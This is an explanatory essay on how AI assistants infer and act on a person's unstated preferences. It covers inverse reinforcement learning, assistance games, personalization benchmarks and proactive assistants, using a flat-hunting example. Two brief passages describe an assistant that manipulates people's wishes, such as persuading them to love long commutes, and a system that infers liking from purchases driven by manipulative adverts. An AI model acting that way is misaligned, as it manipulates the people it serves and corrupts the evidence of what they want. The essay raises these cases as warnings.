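If b is 0, they choose between two flats at random. If one flat is better for them by 100 euros a month, they choose it 73% of the time when b is 0.01 and 99% of the time when b is 0.05.

If a minute is worth v euros to the flat-hunter, the advantage of flat B is 20v − 200 euros. Suppose the assistant considers only two possibilities, v = 5 and v = 15, and thinks them equally likely. If v = 5, flat B is worse by 100 euros, and with b = 0.01 the flat-hunter chooses it 26.9% of the time. If v = 15, flat B is better by 100 euros, and the flat-hunter chooses it 73.1% of the time.

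When the flat-hunter chooses flat B, the probability that v is 15 becomes 0.731 / (0.731 + 0.269) = 0.731. Each further choice between flats like these multiplies the odds by the same factor.

| Choices of flat B | Probability that v = 15, if b = 0.01 | Probability that v = 15, if b = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.881 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.982 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.998 |

Three choices seem to settle the matter only because the assistant considered just two rates. A person with a rate of 30 euros would also choose flat B, so the assistant would learn little about how far above 10 euros the rate is by repeating the same comparison. It would learn more from a choice between flats that differ by 15 euros for each minute saved.

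The calculation also treats the three choices as independent. If the flat-hunter made them all on one evening, just after standing on a delayed train, they are closer to one piece of evidence than to three. The assistant also has to estimate b. If it assumes 0.02 when the true value is 0.01, it becomes as confident after one choice as it should be after two.

### Values and errors

So far b has been positive, which means that people tend to choose what is better for them. Suppose instead that the flat-hunter values a minute at 5 euros and has a b of −0.01, so they tend to choose the flat that is worse for them. Flat B is then worse by 100 euros, and the model again predicts that they will choose it 73.1% of the time. The assistant could not learn which description was right from their choices between flats A and B, however many it observed.

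Choices between other pairs of flats would distinguish these two descriptions. If two flats have the same commute and one is 100 euros cheaper, the person with a b of 0.01 chooses the cheaper one 73% of the time, and the person with a b of −0.01 chooses it 27% of the time.

Reversing the sign of b and of everything the person values gives a second person, who likes high rents and long commutes exactly as much as the first dislikes them but tends to choose the flat they like less. The two minus signs cancel, so the prediction is the same for every possible pair of flats.

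The flat-hunter's choices don't rule this out, although nobody would believe it about a real person. The same problem arises in a more realistic case. Suppose a minute of commuting is as bad for the flat-hunter as losing 15 euros, but when they look at listings they imagine the journey as only a third as long as it will feel. They then choose exactly as if a minute were as bad as losing 5 euros. No record of choices between listings can show whether 5 euros is their true rate or they are misjudging the journey. The assistant should recommend flat A in the first case, but flat B would suit them better in the second.

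Armstrong and Mindermann prove a general version of this. They describe a person with a *reward function*, which scores how good each action is in each situation, and a *planner*, which turns those scores into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that would produce that behaviour from that reward function. The proof is short, because a planner can produce the same behaviour whatever the reward function is. More data would not help, because the proof already assumes the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation.

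The natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the planner and the values. They find that some absurd explanations are among the simplest:

- The person wants nothing, and would behave this way whatever they wanted.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do at every moment, and always succeeds.
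- The person wants to avoid exactly what they do at every moment, and always fails.

A program for any of these explanations needs only a description of the person's behaviour and a few extra lines. A sensible explanation can't be much shorter, because anyone who has it can work out the behaviour from it. It is probably longer, because it has to specify how strongly each bias affects each decision, though Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this without proving it. The reversed explanation is clearly about as long as the sensible one, since it only adds two minus signs.

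The result assumes a reasonable programming language. Someone could design a language that expresses the true explanation in one character, but they would have to know that explanation first. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem either.

*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post about this result, points out that in physics, two theories that always make the same predictions are equally good for prediction. For an assistant the difference matters, because it has to act on what the person wants. Two explanations of the flat-hunter's choices can predict every click equally well and still lead the assistant to recommend different flats.

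### What has to be added to the choices

Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that the task is hopeless. People judge one another's wishes and mistakes all the time, and often agree, so they must share some assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. These assumptions, which Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative assumptions*, concern what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

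The very weak assumption that people prefer to pay less rent for the same flat is enough to rule out the reversed explanation. The formula 20v − 200 already contains this assumption, in the minus sign before the 200. Researchers often include another assumption without mentioning it. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) analyses a version of the logistic model in which b is positive by definition.

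Neither assumption helps with the flat-hunter who imagines the journey as shorter than it is, because the assistant would need to know how people go wrong when they plan. Researchers have built some well-known patterns into their models, such as people's attitudes to risk and their tendency to put too much weight on the immediate future. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which a wrong model of behaviour led to large errors in the inferred values, and a better model reduced them.

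A correction that is right on average can still be wrong for one person. If the assistant triples every flat-hunter's apparent rate because people tend to underestimate journeys, it will recommend flat B to someone who judged the journey correctly and will resent paying the rent.

Another way to separate values from errors is to look at how the person decides. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob, who has been betting confidently, and only four tens would beat her hand. She stays in. She may want the money and have worked out that Bob is unlikely to have four tens. Or she may want Bob to win, because she is attracted to him, and have concluded from his confidence that he has them. These opposite aims lead to the same move. If Alice were a computer program, someone could read the code to see whether she was estimating her chances from the cards or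 from Bob's manner. Nobody can read a brain this way, and its signals would themselves need interpreting.

It is much easier to ask Alice, or to listen to what people say without being asked. If a flat-hunter moves into flat A and complains that "40 minutes feels twice as long as I expected", the complaint is evidence of an error, and no choice between listings could have provided that evidence.

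Talking is also behaviour, so someone could still defend the reversed explanation by saying that the flat-hunter loves the commute and says the opposite of what they mean. To use speech as evidence, the assistant has to assume that people mostly mean what they say, as everyone must to have a conversation. The experiments on trade-off questions also showed that what people say can depend on how they are asked.

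The theorem is therefore a good reason to doubt that a system could learn what someone wants from behaviour alone, with no assumptions. It is a weaker objection to an actual assistant, because its designers can rule out implausible preferences, such as a love of high rents. Ordinary mistakes are harder, because even friends who know the person well might disagree about what they really want.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

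Choosing between two flats is a single decision, but many decisions come in sequences. A commuter decides when to leave, which train to catch and whether to change, and each decision affects what they can do next. In *reinforcement learning*, a system learns to act to collect as much reward as possible over a series of steps. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, the system instead observes someone's actions and infers the rewards that would explain them.

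Inferring weightings also requires a model of how people turn values into actions. Skalse and Abate consider three common ones. In the simplest, people always do what is best for them. The second is the logistic model, applied to the long-run value of each action. In the third, people seek reward but also keep their behaviour somewhat random, which can represent a preference for plans that survive small mistakes. For instance, someone may take a slower direct train because the faster route involves connections they might miss.

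Several reward functions usually fit the same behaviour, so Skalse and Abate ask whether the differences between them matter. The differences are harmless if people follow the logistic model, the observer has learned their behaviour fully, and the environment doesn't change. The inferred rewards then rank every possible plan in the same order as the true ones.

An observer generally learns less from a person who always chooses what is best for them than from one who sometimes makes mistakes, because how often a person makes a mistake indicates how much was at stake. A flat-hunter who chooses flat B every time shows that B is best for them, but not whether flat A or flat C comes second. One who chooses B over A 73% of the time, and B over C 95% of the time, also shows that A is closer to B in value than C is.

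The results are much worse when the environment changes. Suppose someone always chooses flats near a certain station, from which the train to work takes 20 minutes. They may like the short journey, or they may like the area around the station. While the trains run normally, the same flats suit them in either case. If the line closes for two years, they should live elsewhere if they chose the flats for the journey but stay if they chose them for the area, and we can't tell from their past behaviour which it was. Skalse and Abate prove that none of the three models can guarantee good results after even a small change of this kind.

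They also examine what happens when the assumed model of the person is wrong. With the logistic model, a wrong value of b does little harm if there is enough data. An assistant that assumes twice the true b will infer that rent and commute each matter half as much as they do, which leaves the trade-off rate between them unchanged. But a wrong b can make the assistant overconfident when it has seen only a few choices, as the table of choices showed.

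Even a slight error about the person's patience can lead to very large errors in the inferred weightings. Suppose the flat-hunter turns down a flat because builders will be working next door for the first six months. An assistant that overestimates how much they care about the distant future will expect the years of quiet afterwards to make up for the builders, so it will infer that they hate noise intensely. It may then rule out flats with a little traffic noise that the person wouldn't have minded.

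These worst-case results show that a small mistake can ruin the inference, but not how often this happens with real people. They are most worrying for an assistant that learns from someone's routine in one city and then helps them move to another.

### Systems that know they don't know

An assistant could also take into account its uncertainty about what a person wants, instead of settling on one set of values. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this as a game between a person and a robot, which researchers now call an *assistance game*. Both receive the same reward, which depends on what the person wants. Only the person knows what that is, so the robot has to learn it to do well.

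The robot should help satisfy the person's desires rather than adopt them. If it sees someone head for the coffee machine every morning, it should learn to make them coffee, not to want coffee itself. The person also has a reason to teach the robot, because making a cup of coffee efficiently is a poor way to show it where the spare filters are.

One of their examples shows why teaching can differ from doing what you want. A person who needs paperclips and staples can make two items, and then a robot can make either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the person values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51.

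If the person acts only for immediate benefit, they make two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that expects people to act this way infers that they prefer staples, by some unknown amount, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.90. If the person instead makes one of each, their own work is worth only 1.00, but the robot infers that they value both about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person loses 0.02 from their own work and gains 4.10 from the robot's.

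Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated people guiding a robot around a grid. A demonstrator who went straight to the best spot taught the robot where that spot was and little else. One who visited several good spots on the way gave it a much better idea of the rest of the grid. Someone looking for a flat may do something similar by saving one that has the right kind of kitchen, even though they would never rent it. An assistant that assumes they would live in every flat they save will misread that choice.

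What an action reveals about a person's priorities depends on what they would have done if they had wanted something else. For example, if someone saves every flat listing they open, saving one reveals almost nothing about their priorities. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) makes the same point about assistance games in general, where the robot's beliefs depend on the person's whole strategy as well as the action it has just observed.

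An assistant can treat instructions in the same way. After three choices of flat B, the odds are about 20 to 1 that the flat-hunter values a minute at 15 euros rather than 5. The flat-hunter then writes "keep it cheap". If someone with the lower rate is three times as likely to write this, the odds fall to about 6.7 to 1. The probability of the higher rate falls from 0.953 to 0.870, so it is still the more likely of the two. Whether an instruction should count for more than this is a separate question.

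For years, researchers could solve assistance games only in tiny worlds with a handful of possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) used a version of the building game Minecraft with more than 10^400 possible goals. The person knows which house they want to build, and the assistant has to work it out from their actions. The assistant learned to dig out foundations after the person had marked the outline. When it built the walls too high and the person removed one block, it removed the other excess blocks.

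The assistant cut the number of building actions a simulated builder needed from 200 to 158 and placed about 27% of the finished house correctly. An assistant trained with a standard method was almost no help, partly because most of its early guesses were wrong, so it learned to build very little. Real players also needed fewer actions with the first assistant, and rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human.

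This is good evidence that a system can act usefully while still unsure of the goal. But a house in Minecraft has a fixed plan that the player can see, whereas the flat-hunter may still be deciding what they want. Minecraft houses also have regularities, such as level walls, so the system can infer a lot from a single correction. If the flat-hunter rejects one ground-floor flat, the assistant can't safely rule out all the other ground-floor flats.

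Assistance games also face the problem of values and errors, since Laidlaw and colleagues still need a model of how people behave. Armstrong and Mindermann further warn that if a system allows a small chance that people truly want whatever they pursue after someone has influenced them, it may calculate that changing their wishes will work better than satisfying them. For example, flats with long commutes are cheap and plentiful, so an assistant could score well by persuading people to love long commutes.

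### Learning one person's habits from a few records

Most people will give an assistant far fewer observations than these methods work best with. *Latent Preference Modeling for Multi-Session Personalized Tool Calling* (Yoon, Kim and Kim, 2026) tests how well language models can infer a preference that nobody has stated. In its example, a user who has booked a cheap restaurant, visited a free attraction and rented a compact car asks for a flight without mentioning the class. An assistant that has noticed the pattern should choose economy, although the user has never booked a flight.

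The test has 4,695 such requests, based on histories with about 15 sessions each. The researchers compared six methods across five language models. The table gives average scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, for requests that contained no hint of the missing detail. The score falls if the assistant omits a detail or gets one wrong.

| How often the missing detail appears in the history | Whole history in the prompt | Short description checked against the history |
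|---|---|---|
| Several times | 49.2 | 77.6 |
| Once | 39.2 | 71.7 |
| Never | 17.5 | 32.3 |

Yoon and colleagues developed the more successful method, which keeps a short written guess about what the user prefers. After each session, a language model proposes a new version, and a second step checks it against everything the user has done so far. In a comparison using three of the models, the average score was 57.9 with this check and 13.4 when the model rewrote its guess up to five times without it.

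The description added only about 26 tokens (words or parts of words) to the prompt, so a preference the user had never stated could fit into roughly a sentence, like the friend's remark about ground-floor flats.

Even the best method was usually wrong when the detail had never appeared before, the case most like choosing a new flat. The test was also easier than real life in some ways. The researchers assembled the users from existing collections of dialogues and made sure that actions supporting the target preference outnumbered those against it. The test covered only five preferences, such as low cost and energy saving, none of which included a trade-off rate.

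For everyday habits, simple counting may be enough. *Statistical Priors for Implicit Preferences* (Gan, Tang and Liu, 2026) presents an assistant that learns which service a person prefers for each kind of task. If someone asks for a cappuccino, a small program on their device looks up which coffee service they have accepted most reliably. A language model then checks whether the request names a different service. If the person writes "from HouseBrew", that overrides the habit.

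In its simplest form, the program divides the number of times the person was happy with a service by the number of times the assistant tried it. A more elaborate form sometimes picks a service the assistant has rarely tried, in case the person would like it more. Gan and colleagues report that, in a simulated environment they built, their approach made fewer mistakes than assistants that kept the history in a language model's prompt.

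The mathematical analysis shows that the assistant is guaranteed to improve eventually, but slowly. The error from not yet knowing the habit shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of requests, so halving it takes about four times as many requests. That is fast enough for coffee, which someone may order every day, but too slow to help with flats, which people rarely choose.

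The analysis also defines the right answer to an ordinary request as whatever matches the person's habits. This assumes that habits contain no errors, so the analysis doesn't have to separate errors from values. But someone who always orders from the first café listed in an app may prefer that café, or may never have scrolled down to see the others.

### Other reasons for a click

Yoon and colleagues point out that a single past choice may reflect a lasting preference or something incidental. People do much of what they do on a listings site for reasons unrelated to how they weigh rent against commute.

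- **Defaults.** The site sorts flats by travel time unless the user changes the setting. The flat-hunter opens the first ten listings, and all of them are near the centre.
- **Options never seen.** The flat-hunter only ever saves flats without a balcony. The agency they use hardly has any flats with one, so they never had the chance to choose one.
- **Errands for others.** A colleague with two children is moving to the city, and the flat-hunter spends an evening looking for family flats near good schools.
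- **Passing curiosity.** The flat-hunter opens a penthouse at 6,000 euros a month because they want to see the swimming pool.

The second of these, a mistake about which options a person had, can do particular damage. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Skalse and Abate cite work on this error by Freedman, Shah and Dragan and describe its effect as catastrophic in some cases. If the assistant wrongly treats 50 flats with balconies as ones the flat-hunter turned down, it has 50 apparent pieces of evidence for a dislike of balconies that doesn't exist.

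Advertising causes a similar problem because it changes the behaviour the system learns from. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a system that shows people manipulative adverts and then concludes from their purchases that they really like the products. An assistant that puts flats with a "last chance" banner at the top of the list may likewise conclude that the flat-hunter loves them.

An assistant can allow for some of these explanations in its calculation. Suppose it gives each choice of flat B a 50% chance of being an errand for someone else, in which case the choice gives no evidence of the flat-hunter's own priorities. One choice then raises the probability that a minute is worth 15 euros to 0.616 instead of 0.731. Three choices raise it to 0.804 instead of 0.953, provided that each one's chance of being an errand is independent of the others.

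More observations often don't help an AI system much in inferring a person's priorities. If someone spent a whole evening looking at flats for a colleague, every click has that same explanation, and a long record is hardly better than a short one. The system would learn more by asking who the flat was for.

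## Assistants that act on unspoken needs

A *proactive assistant* offers help or acts without being asked, based on what it has observed. It has to judge both what the person wants and whether they want to hear from it. In 2026 several large companies began offering such assistants to the public. An assistant with access to the flat-hunter's browsing might book a viewing of flat B overnight.

### What the assistants of late 2026 do

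OpenAI announced its proactive assistants, called dots, on 29 September 2026. They run on its GPT-6 Astra model, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*, and their tasks include scheduling meetings, arranging travel and budgeting. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s Dots explained* adds that each dot has its own cloud computer with a browser and can connect to more than 4,000 apps.

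A dot's observations depend on what the person connects, which can include their email, calendar, files, health data and finances. OpenAI says in *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* that a dot might notice an unexpected rise in an internet bill and look for a better deal. It might also notice that a television the person bought a few weeks ago now costs 300 dollars less, check the shop's price-match policy, and start a refund request once the person approves. In another of the company's examples, a dot watches rental websites for flats that match someone's budget and preferences.

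When a dot has no task, it does what OpenAI calls proactive research. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* quotes the company's help pages on the limits of this research. The dot can read connected sources and save private notes, but its research tools can't directly send messages, change anything in an app or control a browser. People can write custom rules that give a dot more or less freedom to act alone, but no rule can lift these limits.

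Outside this mode, a dot can do much more, such as fill in a saved login and check out on a shopping site, though the person has to approve every purchase. OpenAI says that since the launch it has made dots less likely to ask for permission they already have, and that they still check before important actions.

Dots also keep memories between conversations. At the end of September, users could not view or edit individual memories, so a flat-hunter whose dot had wrongly recorded that they wanted to live near a school could not look up that note and delete it. Disconnecting an app did not erase what the dot had saved from it. Resetting the dot deleted its memories, but also its conversations and scheduled tasks. OpenAI has since announced a privacy centre for managing what dots can access and do, and how the company uses the information.

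Meta released Muse, an assistant that helps people book travel and manage email, less than a month before dots came out. The research firm Sensor Tower estimated about 2.8 million downloads in Muse's first two weeks. In *Profoundly Proactive*, one enthusiast's impressions after early testing, Siegler (2026) credits Muse's feed of suggestions with helping people who don't know what to ask for. He thinks both Muse and dots have struck a good balance so far, but warns that people will switch off an assistant that interrupts too often or makes "creepy" use of what it knows.

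Google's Personal Intelligence lets the Gemini assistant use data from a person's Gmail, photos and other Google services if the person connects them. Google also has a personal agent, Gemini Spark, which CBS News lists among the competitors to dots. Siegler points out that Google has less need to persuade people to hand over their data, because it probably already holds much of it.

An assistant with access to someone's data can still make suggestions too late. Pulse, OpenAI's forerunner of dots, prepared personalised updates. On its release, *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* warned that people might get tips for a project they had already completed. Similarly, someone who signs a lease on paper on Monday may still get new flat listings on Tuesday.

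### From a screenshot to a suggestion

A research system shows in more detail how an assistant can get from watching someone to making a suggestion. In *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (2025), Omar Shaikh and colleagues describe a program that observes what a person does on their computer and keeps a list of statements about them. For a flat-hunter, it might work like this:

1. **Observation.** The program takes screenshots. They show three listings near a hospital and a timetable for night buses.
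2. **Proposition.** A language model writes statements that would explain what it sees, such as "is looking for a flat near the hospital" and "works night shifts".
3. **Confidence.** Each statement gets a score out of 10. The first might get 9 and the second only 4, since people who go out late also use night buses.
4. **Revision.** When new screenshots arrive, the program finds related statements and updates them. An email with a shift rota could raise the second score to 9.
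5. **Suggestion.** An assistant that uses the list offers to ask the estate agent how noisy the building is during the day.

The researchers tested the program on the email of 18 people, who judged whether its statements about them were right. On average, they rated about 76% of the statements as accurate, and they rated all the statements with the top confidence score as accurate. Five people then used an assistant based on the program for five days, and two asked to keep it.

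These results are encouraging, but the groups were very small. Also, a true statement about a person doesn't establish how much each of their priorities matters to them. If someone works night shifts, an assistant has good reason to ask about daytime noise, but it can't infer from that fact alone how much more rent the person would pay to avoid it.

The method Yoon and colleagues tested, which keeps a short written guess about the person's preference, follows a similar cycle. Before accepting a new guess, it checks whether the person's past actions support it, whether it is general enough to cover new cases, whether an assistant could act on it, and whether it holds over time. The method doesn't attach a probability to the guess, though, and an assistant needs one to decide whether to act on the guess or check with the person first.

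### When to act, ask or stay silent

Eric Horvitz, a computer scientist at Microsoft and one of Shaikh's co-authors, set out a rule for this decision in "Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces" (1999). "Mixed-initiative" means that either the person or the computer can take the next step. His program LookOut read an email the person had opened and estimated how likely they were to want to schedule something. Depending on the estimate, it did nothing, asked whether they wanted help, or opened the calendar without asking.

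The rule is to choose whichever option has the best expected result. Suppose an assistant could book a viewing of flat B. If the flat-hunter wants the viewing, the booking saves them 4 minutes. If they don't, they lose 12 minutes cancelling it and apologising to the agent. A question takes 1 minute to read and answer, and the assistant books only if they say yes. If p is the probability that they want the viewing, the expected results in minutes are:

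- staying silent: 0
- asking: 4p − 1
- acting: 4p − 12(1 − p)

Asking is better than staying silent when p is above 0.25. Acting is better than asking when p is above about 0.92. Applied to some of the probabilities already worked out for the flat-hunter, the rule gives:

| Evidence | p | Ask | Act | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One choice of flat B | 0.731 | 1.92 | −0.30 | Ask |
| Three choices of flat B | 0.953 | 2.81 | 3.25 | Act |
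| Three choices, each with a 50% chance of being an errand for someone else | 0.804 | 2.22 | 0.86 | Ask |

This simplifies by treating the probability that a minute is worth 15 euros as the probability that the flat-hunter wants the viewing. Someone who values a short commute might still not want the viewing because they are busy on Thursday.

The upper threshold depends only on how much time a mistake would waste and how long a question takes. An assistant should act without asking when 12(1 − p), the expected number of minutes lost to a mistake, is less than the 1 minute it takes to ask. If the action were signing a lease and a mistake were as bad as losing 1,000 minutes, the assistant would have to be 99.9% sure. In practice it should always ask before signing a lease, much as OpenAI requires approval for every purchase. Reading a few more listings in the background wastes none of the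 person's time if the guess is wrong, so an assistant can do that on a weak hunch, provided the person doesn't mind what it reads.

The time lost to a question also changes during the day. If the flat-hunter loses 3 minutes to a question because they are concentrating on something else, both thresholds move to 0.75 and asking is no longer the best option at any probability. The assistant should then book the viewing if p is above 0.75 and otherwise stay silent. It could also wait until the flat-hunter is free, but this simple version of the rule leaves that option out.

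An inaccurate probability can lead the rule to the wrong action. An assistant that assumes the flat-hunter chooses twice as consistently as they do calculates a probability of 0.982 after two choices and makes the booking. The correct probability is 0.881, at which the assistant should ask a question instead. The rule also depends on the person reading the question before tapping "yes".

### Noticing what someone hasn't asked for

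*ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models notice needs that a user has implied but not stated. In one conversation, a user has finished planning an event installation and mentions that they will load the car after work the next day. One model wishes them a safe drive, while another suggests packing the car in reverse order so that the things they need first come out first.

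The benchmark contains 198 conversations with 624 scored turns. A planning model decides which details the user will reveal and writes the marking criteria before the assistant answers. A second model writes the user's messages in one of 24 communication styles, such as terse or chatty. The assistant being tested sees only the conversation. A judge marks each answer as a pass, a partial pass or a fail. An offer such as "let me know if you need anything else" always fails.

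The scored turns are of three types. Early in the conversation, the assistant has to infer a need from a single detail. Later, it has to combine several details. At the end, after the user says they are finished, it has to add something useful based on what they said earlier.

The last type was by far the hardest. GPT-5.5 did best of the 16 models, with a pass rate of 37.2%, and 14 models passed less than 20% of the time. Qwen3.5-397B had the highest pass rate on the early turns, at 72.9%, but passed only 17.0% of the final turns.

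A lack of general ability doesn't seem to explain this. Kimi-K2.6 is competitive with GPT-5.5 on several programming and mathematics tests, yet it passed 7.4% of the final turns. Harfi and colleagues suspect that the models differ partly in policy, or what they tend to do, and not only in what they can do. Their test with human raters fits this. When the researchers showed a model the marking criteria for final turns, raters preferred its answers to its ordinary ones in 80% of the 144 comparisons that weren't ties. If a little guidance produces better answers, the model already had much of the ability it needed.

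The benchmark provides less evidence about when an assistant should keep quiet. The planning model creates each scored turn around an unstated need, and a pointless suggestion scores no worse than a polite goodbye, so in Horvitz's terms a wrong action carries no penalty. A model could score well and still bother people with unwanted advice. The tests also predate GPT-6 Astra, so they don't show how well dots would do.

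*AURA* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines how much an assistant should find out before it answers. Someone who asks "where is Lin Wei?" may want to know whether she is free to talk. The system estimates the gap between the literal question and the likely need on a scale from 0 to 1. A larger gap allows it to look up more facts, from none at 0 to five at 1. For the question about Lin Wei, a gap of 0.6 allowed three look-ups, but the system stopped after two because it had learned that she was busy.

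The researchers tested the system in a simulated town with five characters, whose locations were public but whose moods and availability were hidden. On 100 questions with an unstated need, the share of needs covered rose by 0.07 when the system estimated the gap, a small gain but unlikely to be due to chance. The estimates had a correlation of −0.33 with the results, so a larger estimated gap did not mean that looking further was more useful. The system could use the estimate to decide whether to start looking, but the estimate would be a poor input to Horvitz's rule.

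Estimating the gap also reduced look-ups on plain factual questions. The system made 1.40 per question, compared with 8.00 for one that looked up everything, although its accuracy was lower (0.696 compared with 0.766). In a set of 30 questions involving private information, it never used a forbidden tool, whereas the system that looked up everything did so every time. For someone who has connected their email and bank account to an assistant, avoiding forbidden tools may matter more than slightly higher accuracy.

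Neither test requires the assistant to know much about the particular person. Almost anyone loading a car would be glad to have the first things they need on top. Similarly, an assistant could warn the flat-hunter that the trams near flat B don't run on Sundays without knowing how the person weighs rent against commute. It would need to know the person's priorities before deciding whether the lack of Sunday trams rules the flat out.

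### What simulated users leave out

The users in *ProactBench* are characters played by a language model, and the people in the *AURA* town follow fixed rules. Yoon and colleagues' tests had no live users either. Simulation lets researchers give every model the same conversation and know the right answer in advance. But it can't show whether a real person would have wanted the help, how much the interruption would annoy them, or whether they would still think it was useful a month later. Harfi and colleagues partly address this by using human raters, but the raters were judging help offered to simulated users.

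Zhang, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing*, studied real people using a proactive assistant for their own work. For a week, 16 participants wrote in an editor that offered suggestions in a side panel. Each person created one or more "partners" by describing three things in words or choosing them from a list:

- **The partner's role**, such as finding weak evidence or challenging an argument.
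- **The event that might prompt it**, such as a pause or the end of a sentence.
- **The circumstances in which it should speak**, such as when a claim needs an example.

The third setting exists because an event by itself is ambiguous. A writer who pauses may be concentrating, rereading or stuck, and only a stuck writer is likely to welcome an idea. The researchers left all the events unticked at first so that defaults wouldn't influence people's choices.

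Participants used the settings to plan ahead, asking for help where they expected to have trouble. While writing, they often ignored the suggestions to keep their flow. When they did engage with one, they used it to get ideas or check their own work. They found suggestions less intrusive when the display was small and the wording didn't tell them what to do.

These findings suggest that people can put some unspoken needs into words if asked to imagine the situation beforehand. A flat-hunter could similarly write "if I keep going back to a flat that's over my budget, remind me what I'd have left each month". The assistant would then only have to recognise when this was happening.

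The study also shows how easily an assistant could draw the wrong conclusion from an ignored suggestion. If someone ignores a suggestion to keep writing, that is some evidence about the timing but little about whether the suggestion was good. A system that counted every ignored suggestion as a rejection would gradually stop offering help that the person might have liked ten minutes later.

A one-week study of sixteen people can't show how common these reactions are, and the researchers built the editor to explore how people would use it, not to measure whether it improved their writing. They cite an earlier experiment by Yin and colleagues in which a human played the proactive AI while another person wrote a story. The suggestions made the stories more creative, but they came from a human, so the experiment doesn't show that an AI's suggestions would do the same.

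### Notes, retrieval and further training

An assistant can keep what it learns about a person in notes, in searchable records or in the model's parameters. Yoon and colleagues tested several kinds of notes and retrieval. The table gives GPT-5's average scores, out of 100, for filling in a detail that the user had left out of a request. Earlier turns of the conversation contained clues to the missing detail for only some of the requests.

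| What GPT-5 received about the user | Score with clues | Score without clues |
|---|---|---|
| The whole history | 58.8 | 40.7 |
| Snippets retrieved by relevance to the request | 64.9 | 29.6 |
| Extracted facts (Mem0) | 64.7 | 34.5 |
| A structured profile (LangMem) | 66.1 | 40.3 |
| A set of evolving notes (A-MEM) | 66.9 | 46.5 |
| A short description checked against the history | 77.2 | 66.2 |

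Retrieval helped when the conversation contained clues and did harm when it didn't. This makes sense because a search based on a flight request that doesn't mention price is unlikely to return a cheap restaurant meal from March, even though that meal may be the best evidence of which class the person would choose.

The evolving notes scored 61.4 on details that had come up repeatedly, compared with 52.7 for the whole history. On details that had never come up, they scored 19.6, slightly below the whole history's 21.2. Notes about a person's past choices help an assistant repeat them. To handle a new kind of choice, the assistant also needs a note about what the earlier choices had in common, and even the checked description scored only 39.9 on requests involving details that had never come up.

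A short description of a person's preferences can miss how their priorities shift with circumstances. "Prefers cheap options" may accurately summarise a year of bookings but leave out the one time the person paid double for a quiet room before an exam. If the assistant also keeps the original records, it can go back to that booking when the next exam comes up. The assistant can also show the person the description and ask whether it is right, which it couldn't do if the preferences were stored only as adjusted model parameters.

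Jiang and colleagues' *PersonaMem-v2* (2025) compares keeping written notes with further training. Its 1,000 simulated histories contain more than 20,000 user preferences, mostly revealed indirectly. Leading models answered only 37 to 48% of the questions about these preferences correctly. After further training, a much smaller model, Qwen3-4B, reached 53%. A system trained to keep a single written memory of about 2,000 tokens, in place of 32,000 tokens of conversation, did best at 55%.

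The training in this case taught the model how to work out what users want in general, while the information about each user stayed in the conversation or the memory. The result supports training a model to take better notes, but it doesn't show that each person needs a separately trained model.

### Branwen's case for retraining on one person

The writer Gwern Branwen thinks that separate training is necessary. Branwen (2026), in *Guardian Angels*, proposes giving each person a model that imitates their personality, values and preferences, and has founded a company, Guardian Angel Intelligence, to develop the idea. He therefore has a commercial interest in the conclusion. His argument is about "frozen" models, whose parameters stay the same however much someone tells them, and it goes roughly as follows:

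1. Companies train their chatbots to have one agreeable personality for everybody, and a prompt can't fully remove it.
2. A prompt is too small for everything relevant about a person, such as every email they have sent and every book they have read. Retrieval doesn't solve this, because it misses things that nobody knows to search for.
3. Examples in a prompt mostly help a model locate something it already learned in training. If a person's taste lies outside what the model learned, more examples will do little good.
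4. A frozen model doesn't learn permanently from corrections, so an hour spent correcting it is largely wasted.
5. So a model can emulate a person only if its parameters keep changing as it learns about them.

Branwen would update the model continually on the person's new writing and decisions, a technique called dynamic evaluation. The model would also question the person about hard, informative choices, a lot at first and then only a few times a day. Branwen wants to eliminate only wasted interruptions, and he regards an assistant that never asks as untrustworthy. He expects the service to cost more than $1,000 a month at first.

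His main evidence is his own experience. He has published millions of words, yet he reports that putting 100,000 tokens of them into a prompt does not make a chatbot write like him. He also thinks GPT-3 seemed to understand him better in 2020 than GPT-5.5 Pro does now, although the newer model is far more capable. Yoon and colleagues' results give his argument some independent support, since no kind of note or retrieval made GPT-5 reliable on details missing from the history.

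But GPT-3 was also a frozen model that people steered with prompts. If it did imitate Branwen better, his comparison is evidence against the way companies train chatbots more than against prompting, and a frozen model without the chatbot personality might do well. Branwen also says his creative writing results have improved a great deal with prompts that make the model brainstorm, criticise and revise at length. He concludes that much of what seemed to be missing was computation and good context, and a better prompt can supply both.

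Another of his claims is in some tension with the second premise. He suggests that the main differences in people's personalities and moral values may amount to only kilobits of information, and a few kilobits would fit in a paragraph or two. He could answer that a short description is useful only to a model that can act on it, as chess notation is useful only to someone who can read it. That is a fair reply, but it supports giving a model better general training, not necessarily training one on a single person.

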